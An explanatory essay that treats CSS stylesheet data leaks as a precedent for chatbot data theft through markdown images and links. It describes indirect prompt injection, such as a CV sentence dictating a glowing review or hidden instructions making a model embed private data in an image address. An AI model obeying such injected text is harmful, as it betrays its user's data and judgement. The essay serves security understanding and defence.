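# CSS data leaks as a precedent for data theft through images and links in chatbot answers

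## How displaying a page can send data to an outsider

A stylesheet, the set of rules a browser follows to display a web page, can reveal private values on that page to an outside server. A chatbot's formatted answer can also leak its user's data through the address of an image or link. Security researchers have demonstrated the stylesheet leak since about 2008 and the chatbot leak since 2023. The question is whether the older leak is a precedent for the newer one.

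Both leaks work because a browser usually has to contact several computers to display a page, and it sends some information to each one.

### What an image's host learns

A web page reaches the browser as text written in HTML, a markup language that divides the page into elements such as paragraphs, headings, images and form boxes. An element can carry attributes, which are named values that give details about it. A page embeds an image with the `img` element, whose `src` attribute holds the picture's address rather than the picture itself, according to WHATWG (2025), the group that maintains the HTML standard.

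The renderer is the software that turns markup into what the user sees. To display an image, it sends a request to the host named in the image's address, receives the file and draws it. The request contains the whole address, including any parameters after the file name, such as `size=large`. The host can use or ignore these parameters, and they can contain any short text, even if it has nothing to do with the picture.

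Encryption does not change this. It hides the address from anyone along the route, but the host, as the intended recipient, still receives it in full. In *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS*, Miessler (2015) warned developers to keep secrets out of addresses, partly because servers often log them and nobody can be sure where the logs will end up.

Marketing emails have used this mechanism for years. A shop might send a newsletter to ten thousand customers and put a tiny image in each copy, with a different number in each image's address. When a customer opens the newsletter, the mail program requests the image, and the shop's server records the number, the time and the customer's IP address (the network address of the device or its connection). The shop can then tell who opened the message and when. *On Tracking Pixels in Emails* (2026), a recommendation from the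 French data protection authority, CNIL, describes these images as usually very small and generally of no informative value to the recipient; the sender includes them to trigger the request. CNIL treats collecting the identifier and IP address as reading from the user's device, so a sender in France needs the recipient's prior consent unless an exemption applies, according to Inside Privacy's *CNIL Publishes Recommendation on Email Tracking Pixels* (2026).

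CNIL also considers the mail provider, whose software displays the message. The provider can prevent the disclosure by blocking the automatic loading of images. But CNIL holds that the provider is neither a "controller" nor a "processor", the two roles that carry duties under European data protection law, because it does not use the resulting data.

The sender of a tracking image chooses the number before sending the email, so the request confirms that someone opened the email but discloses nothing else in the mailbox. To obtain private content, an attacker needs either a data-bearing address, which has the private data written into it, or a conditional request, which the browser sends only if the page meets some condition. When a conditional request arrives, the attacker learns that the page met the condition. Chatbot leaks rely on data-bearing addresses, while stylesheet leaks rely mostly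 on conditional requests.

### Why the same-origin policy does not stop the request

Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. It stops a malicious page in one tab from reading the account balance of someone logged in to a bank in another. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines an origin roughly as the combination of an address's scheme (such as "https"), host and port (a number that identifies a service on the host). Pages that match in all three can interact freely, and the browser isolates those that differ in any of them.

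Under Barth's account of the same-origin policy, a page generally may not read information from another origin but may send information to it. A page may also use some files that it may not read. Microsoft's *Same Origin Policy Part 1* lists examples. A page may display an image from another origin but not examine its bits, and it may apply another origin's stylesheet but not obtain its text. To display the image or apply the stylesheet, the browser must fetch the file, which means sending a request.

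*Same Origin Policy*, a page on the World Wide Web Consortium's wiki, notes that a web page can send the common GET and POST requests to another origin, but not PUT or DELETE requests, which servers use to replace and remove files. Browsers request images with GET, so this restriction does not block them.

Browsers let pages send requests to other origins because links depend on them. Barth points out that a browser that blocked such requests would stop its users from following hyperlinks. According to the W3C page, each origin could then link only to itself, and there would be no web. Both sources mention a risk of allowing these requests: cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page causes a visitor's browser to send an unwanted command to a site where the visitor is logged in. Barth adds that merely displaying another origin's image leaks its height and width. Browser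 makers knew that sending carried risks and accepted them to keep links and shared content.

The policy also assumes that the site's own developers write all of a page's markup. Barth's example is a login form, whose markup specifies the address that will receive the password. By specifying that address, the developers in effect trust it with the secret. If an outsider manages to supply some of the markup, the browser cannot detect that the developers never meant to trust the address it contains, so it sends the request.

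### Third-party content and two ways to restrain it

Much of what appears on an ordinary website comes from third parties, meaning anyone other than the user and the site they chose to visit, such as an advertising network or a company that hosts fonts. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Content Inclusion in Web Browsers* (Arshad, 2020) cites research in which more than 93% of the most popular websites included scripts (small programs) from external sources. Developers do this for convenience and speed, or to connect with advertising and social media. Arshad calls each inclusion an assertion of trust that the content is harmless, but the site's operator cannot control the content or know what an address will return next month.

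Stylesheets, which can also come from third parties, are written in CSS (Cascading Style Sheets) and consist of rules. Each rule pairs instructions about appearance with a selector, which W3C's *Selectors Level 4* (2022) describes as a structure that can serve as a condition determining which elements match. A simple selector might match every heading. An attribute selector matches only elements whose attribute has, or begins with, a given value. A designer might use one to put a padlock image beside every link whose address begins with "https". The browser may have to fetch that image, so whether it sends a request can depend on the value of an attribute. Attribute-selector leaks exploit this dependence against the user.

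Sites have two common ways to limit what outside content can do. A sanitizer is code that removes or disables dangerous markup in the text of a page before display, and it succeeds only if it recognises what is dangerous. A Content Security Policy (CSP) is an instruction from the site to the browser that lists where images, styles and scripts may come from. The site sends it in the HTTP headers, the lines of information that precede the page itself. web.dev's *Same origin policy*, a guide for developers, shows that a CSP can also keep other sites from embedding a page inside their own. The browser applies the policy when a request is about to leave, so if the policy lists permitted image hosts and markup names another host, the browser does not load the image. A CSP can therefore close part of the gap that the same-origin policy leaves open, provided that the site sets one and keeps the list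 short.

### How a chatbot's answer becomes a formatted page

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model's output has no bold type, tables or pictures in it. What it often has is markdown, a plain-text format that John Gruber released in 2004 with help from Aaron Swartz. Gruber wanted a marked-up document to be readable as it stands, without visible tags, and software can convert it to HTML for display. MacFarlane (2024), in *CommonMark Spec*, sets out precise rules for the conversion. Two of the examples there, without their surrounding paragraph tags, are these:

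| Markdown | HTML after conversion |
|---|---|
| `[link](/uri)` | `<a href="/uri">link</a>` |
| `![foo](train.jpg)` | `<img src="train.jpg" alt="foo" />` |

The top row produces a link that the reader sees as the word "link", and its address is in the `href` attribute. The bottom row produces an image with "foo" as its description and its address in the `src` attribute.

In markdown, an image differs from a link only by a leading exclamation mark. A link ordinarily loads nothing until the reader clicks it, but the renderer fetches an image automatically in order to display it. Rendering also hides the address. Someone reading the raw markdown could notice a strange address with a long string of parameters, but someone reading the rendered answer sees only a picture, or nothing if the picture is a single transparent pixel.

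Markdown can contain HTML as well as links and images. Under MacFarlane's rules, text that looks like an HTML tag passes into the finished page as HTML. A service that accepts markdown from strangers therefore has good reason to clean the result, and GitHub, the code-hosting site, states in the specification of its markdown dialect that it sanitizes the HTML after the conversion. A chatbot's display can follow the same order: the model writes markdown, a converter turns it into HTML, a sanitizer may remove parts of it, and the renderer draws what remains and fetches the images. The model only writes text, and the software around it determines whether an address in that text leads to a request. The company behind the chatbot often writes that software too.

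### What a language model reads

A language model's context is all the text it takes as input when it produces an answer. It includes the conversation so far and usually standing instructions from the company that runs the service. In products that connect to other sources, it also includes uploaded files, emails and web pages the system has retrieved. Much of this text may be private, and some may come from people the user has never met.

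*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides a model's input into a trusted prompt, which contains the instructions, and untrusted data, which the model is to work on. Models do not reliably keep the two apart, because both reach them as text. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in an email, page or file that a language model then reads and follows as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and showed that the person typing to the chatbot could be the victim, whereas most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that person was the attacker.

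The DataFilter paper gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job applicant's strengths and weaknesses. The applicant has added a sentence to the CV telling the model to give a glowing verdict. If the model obeys, the employer reads a recommendation that the applicant in effect dictated.

Such text can reach a model in many ways. Greshake and colleagues list web pages that a search may return, emails that an assistant processes, and passages that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. They also found that invisible text on a web page could affect the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. An attack succeeds only if the planted text enters the model's context and the model then follows it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) argues that some earlier tests showed what happens once a model has retrieved malicious text, but not that an ordinary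 query would retrieve it.

### Getting instructions in and getting data out

Injection means getting instructions into a system, exfiltration means getting data out, and either can happen without the other. In the CV example, the applicant injected an instruction that biased the summary on the employer's own screen, but stole no data. The tracking image sends information out from the customer's device without involving a language model.

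In their survey, Greshake and colleagues treat the methods of delivering an injection separately from the harms that may follow, which include data theft, fraud, the spread of malware and the manipulation of what users are told. Simon Willison, a programmer who has kept a public log of these cases since 2023, uses "exfiltration attacks" to mean prompt injections against a chatbot with access to private information in which the attacker also extracts that information. In the form Willison calls markdown exfiltration, the injected instructions lead the model to add an image to its answer with the data in the image's address, and displaying the answer sends the data. A rendered-markdown leak is this kind of disclosure, through the address of either an image or a link.

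The distinction matters because a company can defend at either end. Willison warns that any model that reads untrusted text may be open to such an attack, so developers should be very careful not to give it a way to send data out, such as markdown images or even outbound links. GitHub took this approach in 2024 when it fixed its Copilot Chat assistant by disabling images from untrusted domains. However, data can also leave by routes other than the display. In a demonstration that Willison recorded in May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT send email contents to an outside address using a plugin, an add-on that could open web pages, rather than an image.

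Stylesheet leaks have the same two steps as chatbot leaks. The attacker has to get a style rule onto the page, and then a request has to carry data back. The first step works very differently in the two cases, because a browser applies a valid style rule exactly as written, while a model may or may not act on a sentence it finds in an email. In the second step, both leaks can use a request that the renderer sends while displaying the content, though if a chatbot's answer contains a link, the request is sent only when the user clicks it.

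## How a stylesheet reveals what is on a page

In a stylesheet leak, the attacker receives only requests, usually for images, and works out what the page contains from which requests arrive.

### From a matching rule to a request

Suppose a website greets its users on their birthdays with a banner, and the banner's HTML has a `class` attribute (a label that helps stylesheets find an element) containing the word "birthday". An attacker who can add one rule to the page can find out whether today is a visitor's birthday:

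1. The attacker writes a rule whose selector matches only an element with "birthday" in its `class` attribute. The rule gives that element a background image stored on the attacker's server.
2. The visitor opens the page, and the browser checks the selector against the elements on it.
3. If the banner is there, the rule applies and the browser requests the image in order to draw it. If the banner is absent, the rule applies to nothing and the browser sends no request.
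4. The attacker reads the server's log. A request for the image means that the page contained the banner.

Archibald's *Third party CSS is not safe* gives this banner as an example and lists other private details that websites keep in attributes. An avatar's file name may contain the user's name, an icon's file name may indicate the user's gender, and the address of an embedded map may contain a place name.

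*Blind CSS Exfiltration*, a 2023 article from the security-testing software company PortSwigger, uses the term "conditional request". The requested image file need not exist. Its address need not contain anything from the page, because the attacker wrote it in advance and knows which condition it stands for.

A missing request is weaker evidence than one that arrives. The visitor may have blocked images, or the browser may be reusing a copy of the image saved on an earlier visit. The site's own stylesheet may also set a different background for the same element, and CSS's order of precedence may make the browser use that background instead of the attacker's.

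### Why repeated answers can reveal a whole value

One yes-or-no answer is enough to reveal a birthday, but it reveals very little about a longer secret. Suppose a page keeps a six-digit code in an attribute. A rule that tests for one code has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, and if no request arrives, the attacker has ruled out only that code. A million rules would cover every code, but the stylesheet would be enormous, and each extra digit would make it ten times larger.

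Attribute selectors can also test how a value begins, which lets an attacker find it one character at a time. If there are ten rules, one for each possible first digit, exactly one matches, and a single request reveals that digit. If it is 4, ten more rules can test whether the code begins with each number from 40 to 49. After six rounds and sixty rules, the attacker has the whole code. For a value of *n* characters, each with *k* possibilities, this method takes *k* × *n* rules, while testing complete values takes up to *k*ⁿ.

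| Secret | Rules to test every complete value | Rules to find one character at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 1 million | 60 |
| Twelve hexadecimal characters (0–9 and a–f) | about 280 trillion | 192 |
| Twenty letters and digits, with capitals distinct | about 7 × 10³⁵ | 1,240 |

The smaller figures assume that the attacker can choose each round of rules after seeing the previous answer. An attacker who writes the whole stylesheet in advance must include second-round rules for every possible first digit, third-round rules for every possible pair, and so on. For the six-digit code, this again comes to slightly more than a million rules.

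*CSS:the bomb inside your inbox* (Heyes, PortSwigger, August 2026) describes an attack that ran into this limit. The target was a login token of twelve hexadecimal characters, and the browser would not load further stylesheets. Guessing the complete token would have taken too much CSS, so Heyes recovered it from shorter fragments. *Scriptless Attacks* (Gerste, 2025), a conference talk that surveys the field, also includes a method based on fragments. The limit therefore makes long secrets harder to obtain, but not impossible.

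### What has to be in place

*Scriptless Attacks* (Heiderich, Niemietz and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper with the same main title as Gerste's talk, examined what an attacker can still do when a website stops every injected script from running. It started from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside someone else's page. The attacker has to inject data into the page, get the browser to execute it, and send the information the script collects to another domain. Websites mostly tried to prevent execution, because many want users to contribute content and so cannot forbid injection.

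A stylesheet can leak data without a script, but only if the attacker's CSS applies to the page, the secret is somewhere selectors can test, and the browser is allowed to send requests to a host the attacker can watch.

Attackers can get CSS onto a page in several ways. A programming error may put text from a web address into the page's styles. A site may let users supply stylesheets, or may filter scripts but not styles out of their contributions. It may also load a stylesheet from another company, which can later change the file. Archibald argues that developers underestimate this last risk, and writes that "CSS is much closer in power to a script than an image." A third-party image affects only its own box on the page, whereas a third-party stylesheet applies to the whole page, including the parts that hold private values.

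Researchers have most often targeted the anti-forgery token, a defence against cross-site request forgery. A site puts a long random value in a hidden field of its form and rejects any command without it. The same-origin policy stops a malicious page from reading the token, so its forged commands fail. But the token is usually in the hidden field's `value` attribute, which CSS selectors can test. An attacker who recovers the token can send a forged command that the site will accept.

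CSS has no selector for the visible text between tags, as Gerste points out. Attribute selectors can therefore expose an account balance stored in an attribute but not one printed in a paragraph. Researchers have found indirect ways to read visible text, mostly through fonts. A stylesheet can limit a font file to certain characters, and Archibald shows that a request for such a file can reveal that the page contains the letter "q". Finding the letter's position is harder. A 2025 technique called Fontleak relies on ligatures, which are single shapes that a font substitutes for a sequence of characters. Lilley (2025) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) noted in the CSS working group's public discussions that the technique requires arbitrary CSS injection.

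These attacks also usually depend on requests to other hosts. Gerste lists the requirements of three techniques for reading attributes, and all three need images from other hosts. A Content Security Policy that permits only a few trusted image hosts therefore blocks the usual way of sending the data out. *CSS Keylogger (and why you shouldn’t worry about it)* (2018) recommended such a policy to site owners. In 2026, Heyes described an exception in which the browser sent no automatic request and the victim sent the information by clicking a link.

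### An attribute's value and what the user types

An HTML form box can have a `value` attribute, which contains the text the page put there when it loaded. If a travel site fills in "London" and the user replaces it with "Paris", the box shows "Paris", but the attribute normally still contains "London" because the browser keeps the typed text separately. Attribute selectors test the attribute, so on an ordinary page they cannot detect a password as someone types it.

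Zbarsky (2012) raised this point on a W3C mailing list about web application security, writing that it was not clear how attribute selectors would leak typed data unless the page had a script "stashing the data into an attribute somewhere". Mike West of Google replied with a link to the paper by Heiderich and colleagues, which had just appeared. Zbarsky agreed that CSS allowed attacks worth blocking, but doubted only that attribute selectors could leak typed text.

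In February 2018 a developer named Max Chehab released a demonstration that depended on the kind of script Zbarsky had described. It was a Chrome extension that recorded what a user typed into a password field, and it became known as the "CSS keylogger". The first step in the instructions, which MyBroadband's *A keylogger written in pure CSS* (2018) reprinted, was to open a website that used "a controlled component framework such as React". React is a widely used library for building web pages. In a controlled component, the page's script manages the contents of the form box, and React copied each change back into the `value` attribute. Selectors could test that attribute, so after each keystroke a rule for the latest character could cause a request.

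Several people worked this out within days. The writer at CSS-Tricks, a site for web developers, at first thought the demonstration could not work because selectors match only the attribute, then found that React copies the typed text into it. Quan (2018) gave the same explanation in the CSS working group's discussion. *CSS Keylogger (and why you shouldn't worry about it)* objected to the name because the keylogger needs a script to copy the text and so is not made of CSS alone.

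The keylogger was also unreliable. According to the same article, it missed repeated characters because the browser does not normally fetch an image it already has. Browsers send requests in parallel, so the letters could arrive out of order, and pressing backspace or moving the cursor would make the record even less accurate. *CSS keylogger* (2018), a longer explanation from that March, called the concept feasible but its accuracy "not that high". It also reported that React's developers had been discussing whether to stop the copying, which had caused other bugs. People disagreed about whether browsers, React or individual sites should fix the problem.

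Attackers can also capture typing without a script or attribute selectors. By 2012, Heiderich and colleagues had built a scriptless keylogger using SVG, a format for drawings, and a flaw listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. In 2026, Heyes captured typed passwords without relying on a framework by showing the victim look-alike form controls. The victim types into controls the attacker supplied, so Zbarsky's distinction still holds for the page's own password box.

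### The 2008 talk and the 2012 experiments

Eduardo Vela, Gareth Heyes and David Lindsay presented early work on CSS attacks in 2008, in a talk called "CSS: The Sexy Assassin" at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference. Vela (2009) conceded on a W3C list that the details were not well explained in public because the conference was invitation-only, and he posted links to the slides and related pages.

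Vela's message lists an attack that reveals which link a visitor has just followed, another that reconstructs their browsing history, and a third that finds active devices on their local network. At least the second and third used the `:visited` selector, which matches links the user has already opened. This selector tests the browser's history instead of an attribute, but the attacker draws the same kind of inference. In a reply on the list, Gregor (2009) sorted the talk's attacks into four categories, including obfuscated code and clickjacking, which tricks a user into clicking something other than what they see. Reading attributes was one of a wide range of attacks in the talk, although Vela wrote that the "CSS attribute reader" had received attention on the list.

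Heiderich and colleagues wrote the first detailed academic account that later researchers regularly cite. They assumed that the attacker could add markup to a page and that no script would run. For their main example, they built a web application that handled credit card numbers, which they chose because sixteen digits are quick to extract.

Their method measured text instead of testing it with selectors. They displayed the secret in a special font that gave different characters, or groups of digits, different known widths. They then used CSS to shrink the box around the text until a scrollbar appeared. The size of the box at that moment revealed the width of the text, and hence which characters it contained. WebKit, the software Chrome and Safari were then based on, could fetch a background image when a scrollbar entered a certain state, so the attacker learned from the request when this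 had happened. To read attribute values, the researchers used a CSS feature that displays an attribute's content as text on the page.

In one test, the method read a 32-character anti-forgery token in fewer than 100 requests. The researchers reported that they could reliably extract the card number, and that determining sensitive content took only a few seconds. They told the Chrome developers about the scrollbar behaviour and recommended that browsers load such images with the page instead of waiting for the scrollbar. A second version replaced the WebKit feature with media queries, standard CSS conditions that can depend on the width of the window. Heiderich and colleagues believed this version could work in all modern browsers. Their public test page for it asked the user to resize the window by hand.

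The researchers used their own test pages, so these results do not show how many real sites allowed the necessary injection. In the tests, anything that changed the layout measurably could serve as the condition for a request, not only an attribute.

The paper rated attribute selectors less highly. It mentioned a "heavy-load" attribute reader that Vela and others made in 2009, and judged the approach unsuitable for random tokens of 32 or more characters. That judgement is reasonable for a stylesheet that has to contain every guess in advance, but it did not hold once researchers could choose new rules after each answer.

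### Form tokens in 2018 and unknown pages in 2023

In December 2016 Curesec's *Reading Data via CSS Injection* described how to use attribute selectors, an ordinary CSS feature, to recover an attribute's value one character at a time. Older methods had depended on features that most modern browsers no longer supported. The new method worked only if the attacker could load the victim's page in a frame (a window inside another page), which most major websites forbade.

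Dylan Ayrey removed that restriction in 2018 with *Stealing CSRF tokens with CSS injection (without iFrames)*. The demonstration recovered an anti-forgery token in about ten seconds, after the user had clicked somewhere on the attacker's page. The token had twenty letters and digits, so there were far too many possible values to test each one. A token of 32 characters, the length Heiderich and colleagues had in mind, would require only about 60 per cent more rules, provided that the attacker can still adapt them.

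Ayrey wrote both the attacking page and the vulnerable one. The vulnerable page blocked script tags but accepted outside CSS, which supported Ayrey's argument that a site can be safe from scripts and still leak data. Ayrey tested the attack only in Chrome, and put both pages on the same origin so that code in the browser could stand in for the attacker's server. The ten seconds were therefore measured under favourable conditions. Mike Gualtieri, another security researcher, also published work on stylesheet leaks that year.

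Ayrey knew which form field held the token, but an attacker who finds an injection flaw in, for example, a company's internal support system may not know what the page looks like. PortSwigger's 2023 article addressed this "blind" situation with a then-new CSS selector that matches an element by what it contains. A rule can use this selector to test for a hidden value somewhere inside the page and attach the image to the page as a whole, so the attacker does not need to know how the elements fit together.

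PortSwigger's tool extracted the names and values of form inputs, the names of larger text boxes, the addresses to which forms send their data, and the addresses of links. These are all attributes, so the tool recovered the form fields and links of an unknown page but not the paragraphs a visitor would read. It supported almost every character on a standard English keyboard, and the process shown in the article took about a minute.

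Researchers have also found stylesheet leaks in real products. Gerste's case studies include two email programs, Mailspring and Proton Mail, in which CSS revealed an internal address the researchers needed for a larger attack. In another case study, injected CSS stole an API token (a secret key that gives programs access to an account) in the background when the victim visited an unnamed cloud service's page for generating tokens.

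### From testing a value to sending it

In all the attribute-selector methods up to 2023, the attacker had to guess the value. A rule could test whether the value began with "a", but it could not copy the value into an address. People who work on the CSS language knew that new features might remove this limit.

Atkins, who edits CSS specifications, described the problem in May 2020. Developers wanted to join pieces of text in CSS, partly so that a stylesheet could build an image's address from an attribute. Atkins pointed out that the same feature would let a rule put the contents of a password field's `value` attribute into an address on an attacker's server. Atkins supported Mike West's earlier suggestion to hide certain sensitive attributes from CSS altogether, including the `value` of form inputs.

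By 2025 researchers had achieved much the same result without waiting for that feature. Gerste's talk describes a technique that leaks an entire attribute in a single request, and credits it to a researcher known as Slonser. One CSS function reads the attribute's text, and another accepts text as the address of an image, so the browser requests an address that contains the secret. As in chatbot leaks, the address carries the data itself rather than just the answer to a question about it. The attacker still has to load a stylesheet from a remote server onto the page.

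PortSwigger's *Inline Style Exfiltration* (2025) showed that data can leak through an inline style alone, without a stylesheet. An inline style sets the appearance of one element through its `style` attribute. It has no selectors, so it previously could not test anything. CSS later gained "if" statements, which let an inline style compare an attribute with a list of possible values and request a different address for each. A filter that removes whole stylesheets but permits inline styles may therefore still allow a leak.

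This method can only recognise a value that the attacker has listed in advance, whereas Ayrey's built up an unknown value character by character. PortSwigger therefore recommended this one for simple data such as user numbers and usernames. One example distinguished between user numbers 1 to 10. When PortSwigger published the article, the method worked only in browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

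The draft CSS standard now restricts the use of attributes in web addresses. In March 2026, anttijk quoted a rule in *Are &lt;url&gt;s with attr() tainted values allowed in custom properties?* that makes an instruction invalid if it uses an attribute's text as all or part of a web address. Accordingly, *CSS Values and Units Test*, which checks browsers against the standard, expects no image when a stylesheet tries to use an attribute's text as the image's address. Another *CSS Values and Units Test* includes a condition on an attribute that leads to an image address, so the tests also address indirect leaks.

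The details were not settled, though. anttijk had raised the issue because one existing test expected browsers to accept a case that the draft seemed to forbid. The rule also does not stop the older method, in which the attacker writes every address in advance and an ordinary attribute selector determines which one the browser requests.

### Whether criminals have used stylesheet leaks

In December 2009 Vela wrote of "waiting eagerly for the first real world attack that exploits this feature", meaning the ability of selectors to read attributes. The work published since then, from Heiderich and colleagues to Heyes, consists of demonstrations by researchers, some on real products, and documents no case of criminals using a stylesheet leak to steal data from a page. Paganini (2026), in *Webmail CSS Attacks Expose a New Risk for AI-Powered Email Tools*, likewise reported Heyes's attacks on major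 webmail services as research findings.

Heiderich and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Jang and others found that several popular commercial websites used history sniffing, the trick based on visited links, to collect information about their visitors' browsing. The study examined sites' JavaScript, and the information came from the browser's history instead of the page, so this is not an example of a stylesheet leak. It shows, however, that companies were willing to exploit a styling feature for data when it was easy. The main browser makers later restricted what a page could learn from visited links.

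In February 2026, attackers exploited a memory error in the code that Chromium-based browsers use to handle CSS. The error could let an attacker run a program inside the browser's protected area. Google described it as a fault "in CSS", and *An exploit in CSS* (2026) asked whether CSS had really caused the year's first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw before its maker has a fix) in these browsers. The flaw did not involve conditional requests, so it is not a counterexample.

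The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. This kind of leak sends image requests, which every browser makes in large numbers, and Heiderich and colleagues noted that a victim would not necessarily notice anything wrong on the page. Attackers may also have had little reason to use stylesheet leaks. If they can run a script on a page, they can read everything on it at once, so a stylesheet leak is mainly useful where a site blocks scripts but allows styles and outside requests.

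## Who was held responsible for stylesheet leaks

A stylesheet leak requires a browser that lets selectors test private values, page code that stores those values in attributes, and a site that allows CSS written by others. Changing any of these would stop the attack, so browser makers, framework developers and site owners could each blame someone else, and they often did for about ten years.

### The W3C discussions of 2009 and 2012

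In December 2009, people on a W3C security mailing list argued over whether attribute selectors had made the web more dangerous. Stachowiak (2009), of Apple, pointed out that a selector could reveal an anti-forgery token in a hidden field but could not read a password as someone typed it.

Daniel Glazman, then a co-chair of the CSS Working Group, blamed injection and cross-site references rather than CSS itself. Barth (2009) replied that in security "the buck stops here", so the group should ask what to do about the threat instead of who had caused it. Glazman (2009) then considered some remedies but disliked the obvious ones. He wrote that blocking stylesheets from other sites would break many web applications, and that making attribute selectors fail or return silly answers in those stylesheets would be "ugly".

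In the 2009 thread *Seamless iframes + CSS3 selectors = bad idea*, one participant suggested that browsers ignore hidden and password fields when applying selectors. Barth replied that this seemed to deal with the immediate problem but felt like blacklisting, and asked what related attacks they had not thought of. Stachowiak proposed hiding only the `value` attribute, because designers have good reasons to select form boxes by type, but soon backed away from this idea and asked which sites were really at risk, starting with those that voluntarily include untrusted CSS.

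Gregor thought the attack added little danger because it works only where the attacker's CSS can already collect visitors' IP addresses. That is a fair point about how many sites are exposed, but it understates the harm, because an anti-forgery token can let an attacker act in the user's name and an IP address cannot. Vela, who had helped present the attacks, wrote, "I think we can't do much about it", and gave no reason.

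By 2012 the same people were discussing whether Content Security Policy should let a site block styles as well as scripts. Barth wanted it to, mainly because an attacker who could inject markup might use attribute selectors to steal passwords and other data. Baron (2012), of Mozilla, asked when a page would ever keep a password in an attribute. Barth (2012) had already acknowledged that the attack might work only on values the page had filled in. Veditz (2012), also of Mozilla, explained that the main concern was the "other data", especially anti-forgery tokens.

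Barth believed that blocking the `<style>` element would be enough to deal with selectors. Zbarsky (2012) replied that this would work only until someone added selectors to inline styles. In 2025, PortSwigger showed that inline "if" statements could leak data, which justified the worry.

This kind of policy lets each site block outside styles but doesn't change what CSS selectors can do. The site has to know about the risk and turn the protection on.

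### The argument over frameworks

The "CSS keylogger" of February 2018 reopened the dispute over who was responsible. It worked only on sites whose scripts copied typed text into an attribute, so those scripts could also be blamed. In *Prevent CSS keylogging*, Jaenisch asked Mozilla to make Firefox warn developers when a stylesheet requested a background image that depended on a form field's value, and to block such requests if they turned out to have no legitimate use.

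Veditz answered that a fix would violate the CSS standard, and that a site using React had in effect installed its own keylogger, which the stylesheet merely detected. Veditz also said that the designers of CSS had rejected selectors for typed text as unsafe. Baron did not remember this and thought those selectors had legitimate uses, but agreed that Mozilla could reasonably decline to make the fix, because a site should not assume that a malicious author of its CSS "can't learn about the contents of your site".

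Jaenisch took the request to the CSS Working Group in March, where Brufau (2018) replied, "don't blame CSS, blame the frameworks that expose passwords as attributes."

React's developers already wanted to stop the copying. *Stop syncing value attribute for controlled inputs* (aweary, 2017) had proposed this two months before the keylogger appeared, mainly because the copying caused bugs. Another developer recalled that React had introduced it because many people were confused when the attribute didn't match the contents of the box, and said that in hindsight this was a poor reason. By 2018, though, other software might depend on the copying. Some developers were willing to make a quick exception for password fields, while others did not want a minor release to break existing sites. A contributor named april found what looked like many thousands of projects on GitHub that copied passwords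 into attributes, and asked for at least a warning in React's documentation.

In August 2018, nhunzaker submitted code to stop React copying an input's current value into its value attribute (*Stop syncing the value attribute on inputs*). A later copy of React's source code lists this change among future ones, but has it switched off. React's developers found the behaviour hard to withdraw even where they agreed it was a mistake.

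### Archibald's case against fixing only passwords

In *Third party CSS is not safe*, Archibald rejected both proposed fixes, which were to hide password values from selectors or have React store them differently. He argued that a site that loads someone else's stylesheet accepts that it can change what the page shows, send requests that depend on the page's contents and respond to what the user does. Either fix would prevent one use of these abilities and create a "false sense of security" about the rest.

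A password can easily end up somewhere the fix does not cover. React might move the typed text to an attribute with another name. A site might turn the password box into an ordinary text box so that users can check what they typed, or build its own password control that exposes the contents in an attribute. Browsers would also have to protect all the other private data that sites keep in attributes.

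CSS can also deceive users without reading any attribute. Archibald describes a stylesheet that places a harmless text box, perhaps the site's search field, over the password box, so that users type the password into a field the fix does not cover. Other examples involve no data theft. A stylesheet could put an extra digit in front of every price, or make a delete button invisible and lay it over something the user is likely to click. It could also hide the page behind a fake error message for a small share of visitors, which the site's developers would struggle to reproduce. Rules that respond to the pointer can reveal which buttons a visitor hovers over or presses.

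Archibald recommended that sites load third-party CSS only from sources they trust. A site could use a Content Security Policy as a backup, along with Subresource Integrity, which makes the browser reject a file whose contents do not match a fingerprint recorded in advance. In the working group's discussion, Archibald (2018) wrote that React was doing nothing inherently bad and that the fault lay with whoever had trusted third-party items that did not deserve it.

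The examples strongly suggest that a fix for password fields would leave many other attacks possible, but they do not show that it would make anyone less safe. That would happen only if the fix led developers to relax and accept CSS they would otherwise have refused, and Archibald offers no evidence that it would. A partial limit might still make attacks harder without changing how careful anyone is.

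### How partial limits worked for browsing history

Browsers tried a partial limit on another stylesheet leak, which exposes browsing history through the `:visited` selector. A hostile page could list thousands of addresses as links and check which ones the browser styled as visited. Mozilla's *privacy-related changes coming to CSS :visited* (2010) cites tests that checked 210,000 addresses a minute by using a script to read the styles.

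In December 2009 Gregor had reported the view that preventing such leaks was not worth the effort. A script could always notice a change in layout, Gregor wrote, unless browsers drew up a careful list of the styles they would allow on visited links. Less than four months later Mozilla announced that it would do almost exactly that. Mozilla's *Plugging the CSS History Leak* sets out three changes:

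- Visited links could differ from unvisited ones only in colour. Firefox would ignore any other difference, including one that loaded an image or altered the size or position of text.
- Firefox would work out both sets of styles for every link, so that the time it took would reveal less.
- A script that asked for a link's style would always receive the unvisited version.

The first change also stopped the version of the attack that used no script. Stamm (2010), in *turning off the :visited privacy leak*, accepted that Mozilla would have to break the web, "but only a little bit". Some sites had marked visited links with a tick, which the change prevented, and one reader with a colour vision deficiency objected angrily to a rule that let sites mark them only by colour.

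Mozilla acknowledged that browsers would still leak information in other ways but argued that stopping the most effective attacks was a big win for privacy. In the comments, Stamm estimated that many of the remaining timing attacks could check only tens of links a minute, thousands of times slower than the attacks the fix stopped. The security researcher Robert Hansen was unimpressed, partly because the change covered only Mozilla's users, according to Softpedia's *Styling possibilities for visited links will be limited*. That objection soon weakened because WebKit, which Chrome and Safari then used, got basic protection at almost the same time in 2010 as Firefox's engine, according to Kaspersky's *Turning purple*. Some of the work took longer to reach users, and Launchpad's *CVE 2010-5074* lists Firefox versions before 4.0 as still open to a timing attack.

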